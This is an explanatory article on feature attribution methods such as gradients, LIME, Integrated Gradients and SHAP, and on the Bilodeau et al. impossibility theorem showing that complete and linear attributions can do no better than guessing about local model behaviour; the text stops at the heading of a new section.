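# Impossibility theorems and disagreement between methods in feature attribution, and what they mean for circuit research

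## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to that output. The model might be a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, and the features might be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a sentence. People usually read a positive number as meaning that the feature raised the output, a negative number as meaning that it lowered the output, and a number near zero as meaning that it did not matter. These readings are all open to doubt, because a proof shows that users of some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing when they predict how a model would behave if a feature changed, and because different methods often give conflicting numbers for the same prediction on real models. Both problems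 stem from how the methods define their numbers.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes three cases in which people want to know what a model would output if an input were different. In the first, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, and the applicant wants to know what to change, such as whether a higher credit score would help. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse. In the second, a hospital's model predicts disease from X-rays, and a radiologist wants to know whether the prediction depends on a watermark on the film, which is a spurious feature that a sound model would ignore. In the third, Liu and colleagues took attributions close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the trials' measure of survival.

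An early experiment suggested that attributions could help. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image contributed to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small and the researchers had planted the flaw, so the result establishes only that an attribution can expose a spurious feature.

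### Slopes and local fits

A feature attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_p)$ and gives each feature $i$ an attribution $\phi_i$. Methods differ mainly in what they compare $x$ with. Some compare it with nearby inputs, and others with a baseline, which is either a single reference input, such as a black image, or a distribution of reference inputs.

The cheapest method is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

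$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. It does not use a baseline.

On image classifiers the gradient tends to produce speckled maps in which scattered pixels score highly for no visible reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allowed that the speckle might be a faithful picture of the network, but suspected that it came from derivatives that swing sharply over distances too small for a person to notice. Their remedy averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

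$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 copies changed little. They judged this by eye, since nobody has a correct map to compare with. SmoothGrad has no distant reference input either, only a cloud of neighbours. (Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, put absolute values inside the average. The original formula keeps the signs, and the calculations below follow it.)

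A gradient is a rate, whereas a contribution is an amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, bring out the difference with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested in two places. The gradient is $(1.05,\,10)$ whatever the investor put in. But suppose the sums were 1,000 and 10. Then the first investment accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for only 100. Gradient times Input produces these amounts by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value:

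$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states that the multiplication introduces a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, as a result, if zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, even when the classifier used the ball to classify the image.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the husky experiment, needs no derivatives. It switches random parts of the input off, by deleting words or turning patches of an image grey, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

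$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2+\Omega(w).$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts are on, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original input, and $\Omega$ penalises fits that use too many features. The attributions are the fitted weights $w_i$. The grey patch or missing word is the baseline.

### Comparison with a baseline

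Gradients miss a feature's effect once the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent, and they represent absence with a baseline input $x'$. They suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model.

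The most direct comparison removes one feature at a time. It sets feature $i$ to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, and records the drop in output:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by }x'_i).$$

Ancona and colleagues use this with a baseline of zero under the name Occlusion-1.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all the features together. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

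$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In the levelling-off example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average derivative of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

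Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to bring six earlier explanation methods into one framework, which they called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The features join one at a time, and each receives the change in output at the moment it joins. Since that change depends on which features are already there, SHAP averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the result is

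$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{\lvert S\rvert!\,(p-\lvert S\rvert-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

There is more than one way to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. That is hard to compute, so most software keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and draws the others from a baseline distribution, typically the training data, independently of the features in $S$. The two definitions agree when the features are independent but can differ otherwise. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their results for the second definition, and "SHAP" refers to that version from here on. With a single baseline input $x'$, $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ come from $x$ and the rest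 come from $x'$.

### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not think experiments could settle which method was right. Suppose a researcher scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and the model's confidence hardly drops. The attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving strangely, or the scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. So they wrote down properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them. Later theory relies mostly on two of these properties, in the form that Bilodeau and colleagues give them.

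Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the average output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X),$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. If the baseline is a single input $x'$, the right-hand side is simply $f(x)-f(x')$. The same property goes by the names efficiency, summation-to-delta and local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it as a check that the accounting leaves nothing out, which matters most when people use the model's score as a quantity, as in setting an insurance premium. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness is what gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. An attribution of 0.3 from a complete method is 0.3 of the output's change, in the output's own units.

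Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity for models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$. Each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. For example, if income and age enter a credit score as separate terms, changing the age term must not change the attribution of income. Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires the attributions for any weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the attributions for each. Together with their rule that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution, this implies the narrower property. They wanted attributions to preserve whatever linear structure a network has. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the practical example of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models with fixed weights, and whose output one would like to explain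 by explaining the output of each model.

Integrated Gradients is complete because of the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the path. Its derivative is $\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals $g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$. This argument requires the path to avoid the model's kinks almost everywhere, and Bilodeau and colleagues, citing Lerma and Lucas, note that the original paper's assumptions do not guarantee this. For example, the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs entirely along the kink of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

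Shapley values also sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. When features are added one at a time, in any order, the resulting changes in output sum to this difference, so averaging each feature's change over all orders gives the same total.

Linearity is much easier to satisfy. For a sum of one-feature functions, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign feature $j$ the amount $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E f_j(X_j)$. The gradient assigns it $f'_j(x_j)$, and the attributions from SmoothGrad, Gradient times Input and one-at-a-time removal also depend only on $f_j$. LIME is the exception, because its original regression has no intercept, so a constant in the model affects the weights, and because it limits the number of features, so a strong feature can displace a weaker one. Among the methods described here, completeness therefore distinguishes Integrated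 Gradients and SHAP from the rest.

### One function, seven attributions

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$ equals 1 at the input $(1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$, so a complete method's attributions must sum to 1.

The partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, so the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(1,2)$. Gradient times Input multiplies both components by 1, so it also gives $(1,2)$. For SmoothGrad with independent noise on the two features, the average of $(1+\varepsilon_2)^2$ is $1+\sigma^2$ and the average of $2(1+\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2)$ is 2, so the attribution tends to $(1+\sigma^2,\,2)$ as the number of copies grows.

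Removing either feature sets the product to zero, so each feature gets credit for the full output. The attribution is $(1,1)$, which counts the same unit of output twice.

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ is added, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. If $x_2$ is added first, $x_1$ gets the credit. The average is $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

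Integrated Gradients follows the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the partial derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$:

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23.$$

LIME's attributions depend on its settings. Suppose it samples the four on-off combinations equally often, with no penalty, and gives weight 1 to the original input and weight $b<1$ to the two inputs with one feature off. It then minimises $(1-w_1-w_2)^2+b\,w_1^2+b\,w_2^2$, and the solution is $w_1=w_2=1/(2+b)$, which is between a third and a half. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes this kind of regression compute Shapley values exactly. Their weights force the fit to match the model at the original input, which here gives each feature one half.

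| Method | Baseline | Attribution of $(x_1,x_2)$ | Sum | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | $(1,\,2)$ | 3 | no | yes |
| Gradient times Input | zero, built in | $(1,\,2)$ | 3 | only if the model is linear | yes |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | none, only nearby noise | $(1.01,\,2)$ | 3.01 | no | yes |
| LIME, settings as above | the "off" state | between $(1/3,\,1/3)$ and $(1/2,\,1/2)$ | below 1 | no | not in general |
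| Removing one feature at a time | chosen by the user | $(1,\,1)$ | 2 | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | chosen by the user | $(1/3,\,2/3)$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| SHAP | chosen by the user, often training data | $(1/2,\,1/2)$ | 1 | yes | yes |

Only the last two rows sum to the output, and they disagree because the two methods use the model at different points. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) observes that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs at the hybrid inputs. Here those are the four corners of a square, where every coordinate is 0 or 1 and squaring changes nothing, so $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same Shapley values. Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal, where squaring does change the result. It gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$, as Sarpong and Commey work out, but not for $x_1x_2^2$. Both methods also depend on the baseline. If it moves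 from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, both assign $(0,1)$ because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline value, while the gradient is still $(1,2)$.

Some of these numbers predict how the output changes when a feature changes. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by 0.0201, close to the 0.02 that the gradient implies. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 1, which is the value given by one-at-a-time removal. The two thirds from Integrated Gradients and the one half from SHAP match neither change. They are shares of a total, and it is not obvious what a loan applicant or a radiologist, who needs to know how the model responds when one feature changes, can infer from a share.

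It is also unclear what to do when the numbers conflict. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their own method assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. They conceded that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, since each is right about its own comparison. This view is easy to accept for $x_1x_2^2$, where anyone can check every entry by hand. But someone who gets $(1,2)$ from one program and $(1/2,\,1/2)$ from another, for a network too large to check, still has to decide whether $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$, and whether the results differ because the programs make different but sound comparisons or because one of them is wrong.

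## The proof that complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) studied whether a user can tell from the attributions for one input how the model's output would respond to a change in one feature. They proved that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing without them.

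### The question as a hypothesis test

A model's local counterfactual behaviour at an input $x$ is how its output changes as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of $x_j$ while the other features stay fixed. The user has to choose between two hypotheses about this behaviour. For the radiologist who worries about a watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the watermark changes, and the alternative is that it changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. For the loan applicant, the null hypothesis could be that the output rises with the credit score, and the alternative that it falls.

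A test is a rule $h$ that turns attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Reject if the watermark's attribution is above 0.1" is a test whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the definition also admits rules that involve tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by two numbers familiar from medicine. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A medical test has an average specificity over many healthy patients. Here both numbers are worst cases over models:

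$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\phi(f)).$$

$\mathcal F_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, $\mathcal F_1$ contains those for which the alternative is true, and "inf" means the lowest value over the set.

A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. In the theorem, random guessing means ignoring the attributions and rejecting with probability $q$, which need not be 1/2. Whatever the model, this gives a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, so the two always sum to 1.

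### The assumptions and the result

The theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The first is that the baseline distribution has some of its mass outside the range from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$. A single baseline input meets this condition if its value for feature $j$ is more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$. A baseline drawn from the training data nearly always meets it, since some people in the data will have a credit score well above or below the applicant's.

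Second, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, so that any behaviour inside the range can be combined with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$, meet this condition because each unit adds a kink to an otherwise straight line.

Under these assumptions Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every test based on a complete and linear method has

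$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h).$$

The two assumptions are sufficient for the result but not necessary, so a user can break one and still have the problem. For example, a black pixel compared with a black baseline breaks the first assumption, but Integrated Gradients always gives that pixel an attribution of zero, so the user still learns nothing.

### How the proof works

The proof builds pairs of models that behave differently near the input but get identical attributions. One way to do this is to add a single ReLU unit.

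Consider models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity means that feature $j$ gets the attribution that the method would give to $f_j$ if $f_j$ were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that attribution, because in a model with one feature there is nothing else to share the total with:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E f_j(X_j).$$

The first term depends on the model's output at the input, while the second depends on its output everywhere the baseline distribution assigns probability, which by the first assumption includes points outside the range.

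Now take any behaviour $g$ inside the range and any target number $c$. Suppose the baseline has some mass to the right of the range (if all of it lies to the left, the mirror image of the argument works). Define

$$f_j(t)=g(t)+b\,\max(0,\;t-x_j-\delta).$$

The added term is zero throughout the range, so the model still behaves like $g$ there. Outside, it changes the average output at the baseline by $b\,m$, where $m=\mathbb E\max(0,\,X_j-x_j-\delta)$ is positive. The attribution becomes $g(x_j)-\mathbb E g(X_j)-b\,m$, and setting

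$$b=\frac{g(x_j)-\mathbb E g(X_j)-c}{m}$$

makes it exactly $c$. So for any local behaviour and any attribution there is a model that has both.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true for one model and the alternative is true for another, and both models have attribution $c$. The test cannot distinguish them, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $q=h(c)$ for both. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$, so their sum is at most 1.

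Adding the other features' attributions or the model's output at $x$ does not improve the test. The two models can depend on every other feature in the same way, which makes those attributions match. They can also give the same output at $x$, so it would not help if a bank disclosed the applicant's score along with the attributions.

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every complete method must assign the feature an attribution of $f(1)-f(0)$.

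| Model | Output for $t$ up to 0.8 | Output for $t$ above 0.8 | Attribution | Behaviour near $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t$ | $t$ | 1 | rises |
| B | $1.5t$ | $2-t$ | 1 | falls |
| C | $1.25t$ | $1$ | 1 | flat |
| D | $2-1.5t$ | $t$ | $-1$ | rises |
| E | $-0.25t$ | $t-1$ | 0 | rises |
| F | $0$ | $0$ | 0 | flat |

A user who receives the attribution 1 could be looking at model A, B or C. Models A and D are identical from 0.8 upwards, but their attributions have opposite signs. All of these models are simple, with at most one kink and no slope steeper than 1.5.

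Most tests do worse than the inequality allows. Every attribution value occurs under both hypotheses, so specificity is worst at the value where the user is most likely to reject, and sensitivity is worst where the user is least likely to. The two worst cases sum to exactly 1 only if the probability of rejecting is the same at every value, which means that the user ignores the attribution. The natural rule for recourse, to read a positive attribution as "rising" and a negative one as "falling", scores 0 on both, because it is wrong for model B in one direction and for model D in the other. A coin flip does better by this measure because it is right half the time for any model.

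### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues derive corollaries for the two tasks. For recourse, suppose the table's output is an approval score. An applicant whose feature has an attribution of 1 might infer that increasing the feature would raise the score. Increasing it from 1 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.1 under model A but lowers it by 0.1 under model B.

In model E, the feature has an attribution of zero although the output moves one for one with it, so a zero attribution does not show that a model ignores a spurious feature such as a watermark. In model C, the feature has an attribution of 1 although changing it by up to 0.2 has no effect on the output. The example of model E also affects the cancer-trial analysis by Liu and colleagues, because near-zero attributions are not enough to infer that the eligibility criteria did not matter unless something known about the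 model supports the inference. The theorem does not show that the criteria did matter.

A non-zero attribution still supports a weaker inference. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give zero to a feature that the model ignores everywhere, so a non-zero attribution proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere in the region that the method compares, which for model C is between 0 and 0.8. This may be all the radiologist needs. If the watermark has a clearly non-zero attribution, the model has learned to use it, whether or not a small change would alter this patient's result.

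### Why the gradient can succeed

The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At $t=1$ the gradients of the six models are $1$, $-1$, $0$, $1$, $1$ and $0$, which is correct in every row. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can answer such questions when the change in the feature is small enough. This works because a piecewise linear function coincides with its tangent up to the next kink, and a smooth function stays close to its tangent near the point where the tangent is taken.

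Asking about smaller changes does not help a complete and linear method in the same way, because the theorem holds for every $\delta$ above zero. If the user asks about changes of 0.01 instead of 0.2, moving the kink from 0.8 to 0.99 produces a new pair of models with equal attributions and opposite slopes.

The gradient, too, is reliable only for small enough changes to the input, and how small depends on the model. In model B the gradient is $-1$, so a user would expect a drop in $t$ from 1 to 0.6 to raise the output to 1.4. The output falls to 0.9 instead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It defines an explanation as informative if, on a random finite sample of inputs, it can rule out some combination of outputs that the prediction alone left open. Gradients are not informative in this sense if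 the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have the required slope at $x$ and bend away from it immediately. They remain uninformative if the slope is known never to exceed some limit, but become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

Limiting how fast the slope can change also makes complete and linear methods informative, but a weaker limit is enough for the gradient. Suppose the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most $\beta$ per unit. If the gradient at $x$ is $s$ and $|s|>\beta\delta$, the slope keeps its sign within $\delta$ of $x$. An attribution divided by the distance $d$ to a single baseline below the input gives the average slope between the two points, and the slope at $x$ can differ from that average by as much as $\beta d/2$. The gradient's error therefore grows with the size of the change the user has in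 mind, while the attribution's error grows with the distance to the baseline, which is unrelated to the user's question. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and an attribution of 1, the user can conclude that the model is rising at the input if $\beta$ is below 2. Model B doesn't meet this condition, because its slope falls by 2.5 at a single point.

### Models drawn at random

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the bad cases are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a family of one-feature models,

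$$f(t)=a\,t^n-t,$$

in which the number $a$ is random. At the input 1 the slope is $na-1$. With a baseline distribution of mean 0, the attribution is $a\,(1-\mathbb E X^n)-1$.

When $n=2$ and the baseline's second moment, $\mathbb E X^2$, is 0.6, the slope is positive if $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution, $0.4a-1$, is positive only if $a$ is above 2.5. For any $a$ between these values, the slope is positive but the attribution is negative. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30 per cent of the time.

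A user who relied on the sign of the attribution would be right in 69.8 per cent of draws. That is only 0.7 percentage points better than ignoring the attribution and always answering "falling", which would be right in 69.1 per cent.

If the second moment is 1, as is standard for normalised data, the attribution is $-1$ for every value of $a$, so it contains no information about the slope.

With a second moment of 0.6, a user who knows that the model belongs to this family can do much better than by reading the sign. The attribution determines $a$, which gives a slope of $5\phi+4$, so the model is rising whenever the attribution is above $-0.8$. The 30 per cent is the error rate of the usual way of reading attributions in one family of models, and knowledge of the family can remove it. The calculation shows that failures need not be rare, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in networks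 trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on such networks and found that the usual tests performed close to guessing.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem applies to users who see only the attributions. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. For example, an applicant who wants to know what the model would predict if their income were 5,000 higher needs to run it only once.

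It takes more work to establish that no change within a range has any effect. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a brute-force test that evaluates the model $n$ times within the range and rejects the null hypothesis if the output ever differs from $f(x)$. A model that is truly constant in the feature never triggers a rejection, so the specificity is 1. For sensitivity they assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. Such a model cannot jump to a new value and back. If its output departs from $f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also differ from $f(x)$ over a stretch around that point, and the length of the stretch is proportional to $\varepsilon/L$. Random queries have a fixed chance of landing there, which leads to their formula:

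$$\text{Sens}=1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

The constant depends on where the change sits, since a change at the edge of the range occupies less of it and is harder to hit. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that needs roughly 20,000 queries. If each query has about one chance in 9,500 of detecting the change, 20,000 queries have an 88 per cent chance of detecting it, and reaching 90 per cent takes about 22,000. Integrated Gradients, by comparison, needs a few hundred gradient evaluations at most and covers every feature at once. Spacing the queries evenly across the whole range, less than $2\varepsilon/L$ apart, guarantees detection, because every point is then close enough to a query for the change to show.

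The brute-force test succeeds where attributions fail because it evaluates the model near the input, the region in question. The Lipschitz assumption does not explain the difference, since all six models in the table are Lipschitz with $L=1.5$ and their attributions are still no guide to their behaviour near the input. The test's 20,000 evaluations take little time for a credit model that runs in microseconds, but they may take much longer for a large network with many features to check.

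### Models and methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they violate the second assumption. If $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the attribution of feature $j$ is $w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb E X_j)$, and a user who knows the baseline can divide by $x_j-\mathbb E X_j$ to recover $w_j$ exactly. The sign of the attribution alone can still mislead. If a model's score rises with income, an applicant whose income is below the baseline average gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise their score.

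Conditional SHAP, the version that averages over the features' joint distribution, is outside the theorem for a different reason. Suppose two features are always equal and the model uses only the first. Knowing either one then reveals the other, so conditional SHAP splits the credit between them, and the second feature's attribution changes whenever the model's function of the first does. This violates the form of linearity that the proof requires. It also means that a feature the model ignores can get a substantial attribution, so being outside the theorem does little to make conditional SHAP useful for finding spurious features.

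A third way to avoid the theorem is to move the baseline closer to the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) traces a problem with SHAP to its reference distribution, which covers the whole population even when the user cares about one input. It proposes a version that draws references from the input's neighbourhood. If the whole baseline lies within the range the user is asking about, the first assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies. For example, with a single baseline at $x_j-\delta$, the attribution in a one-feature model is $f(x_j)-f(x_j-\delta)$, which is the effect of one change the user might care about. However, the attributions then no longer describe the difference between this applicant and a typical one, which was the purpose of a population baseline.

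The proof uses only additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, so the result applies even where people often say SHAP works best. Günther and colleagues reach the same conclusion by another route, for tabular data and models made of decision trees. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A tree of unlimited depth can match any finite sample of predictions with tiny leaves that contain no such points, so its SHAP values at the input can still be anything. SHAP is therefore uninformative for deep trees, and also for sums of deep one-feature trees, but becomes informative when the depth has a known limit.

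Günther and colleagues describe being informative as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how far an informative explanation can fall short of being useful. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One tree outputs 0 below 0.9 and 1 from there on. Another outputs 0 below 0.5, 2 between 0.5 and 0.9, and 1 above that. Both trees are shallow and both give the attribution 1, but lowering the feature to 0.8 reduces the first tree's output to 0 and raises the second's to 2. A user who knows that the tree is shallow can exclude some models, but still can't tell whether lowering the feature would raise or lower the output, which they need to know for recourse.

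Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same rich classes, because each one constrains the model only on a set that can be arbitrarily small. Plotting a feature's SHAP values across a whole dataset, as practitioners often do, therefore doesn't solve the problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, published in 2026, shows that the user also needs a bound on how much each feature's attribution varies across a region. The attributions at each input sum to the output minus a constant, so if the attribution of feature $j$ varies by at most $\varepsilon_j$ across the region, the output varies by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_p$ there. SHAP values with such bounds are informative, but users rarely have them. To check the bounds, users would need SHAP values at many neighbouring inputs,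 and they could instead compare the model's outputs at those inputs directly.

### Objections

One reply is that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were never meant to answer local questions. They divide up the difference between an output and its baseline, and they do this correctly in every case in the table. Models A, B and C all rise by 1 between 0 and 1, so an attribution of 1 is correct for each. This reply describes the methods accurately, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. An insurer who wants to split a premium into shares, for example, has no reason to worry about slopes.

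But many users do want to know about slopes. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who reads the contributions as a guide to how a patient's outlook would change if someone acted on the highest-scoring feature. The loan applicant and the radiologist are in the same position. If the methods were never meant for such questions, users should draw the same conclusion from the objection as from the theorem, and the only disagreement is over whether to blame the method or the user.

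The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* raises a more practical objection, directed at criticism of explanation methods in general. It argues that a scenario in which a method misleads is not enough reason to reject the method, which should be judged by whether it does more good than harm across its actual uses. The post concedes that nobody has a representative sample of those uses. It adds that for linear models, a plot of SHAP values against a feature reproduces the slope of the feature's coefficient, and that for additive models with smooth components, the plot follows the component's curve.

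Both examples are correct and consistent with the theorem. A linear model violates the second assumption. In the additive example, the reader has many attributions and also believes that the curve between them is smooth, which is the sort of outside knowledge that makes explanations informative. It is also fair to object that a worst case doesn't show how often a method fails, since a method could have a worst-case sensitivity of zero and still be right about most models that people build. But these counterexamples are hard to dismiss as rare, because one kink between the baseline and the input is enough and a ReLU network usually has a great many. Anyone who wants to draw the inference therefore has to show that their particular model is well behaved. Günther and colleagues similarly accept explanations as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm,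 but object to them in high-risk settings where people expect to rely on the answer.

### Two misreadings

Completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem assumes a method with both properties and derives a consequence, so it would be vacuous if no such method existed. Some recent papers nevertheless describe it as a contradiction between axioms. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), for example, write in the introduction to *The Attribution Impossibility* that Bilodeau and colleagues "prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

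Sarpong and Commey make a related mistake. They say the result shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and infer that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. The first claim is defensible if one of the requirements is that attributions reveal local behaviour in a rich class of models. But the inference does not follow, because the theorem compares two models under one method, whereas disagreement is between two methods applied to one model. The proof uses only sums of one-feature functions, for which all complete and linear methods give the same attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP differ on $x_1x_2^2$ because its features interact, which they do not in such sums. Two methods can therefore agree perfectly and both be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes.

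A reader who mistakenly believes that completeness and linearity conflict might look for a method that gives up one of them and expect that to solve the problem. The theorem does not cover methods that give up completeness, but it also does not cover a method that ignores the model altogether, so falling outside the theorem does not show that a method is better than guessing.

Requirements for attributions can contradict each other, but under different conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. This can happen with a model that always outputs 1. If the attributions must sum to the output itself, the method has to distribute 1 among the features. But none of the features affects the output, so a method that gives irrelevant features zero attribution can't meet that requirement.

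## Other theorems on properties that cannot be had together

The random-guessing theorem concerns only how well attributions indicate a model's local behaviour, but people want other things from them too. A loan applicant told which change would help expects a nearly identical applicant to get nearly identical advice. An auditor wants features that don't affect a decision to score low, and wants the ranking of features to stay the same when the model is retrained. Four further results show that such properties conflict with one another or with how popular methods work.

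### Useful directions and continuity

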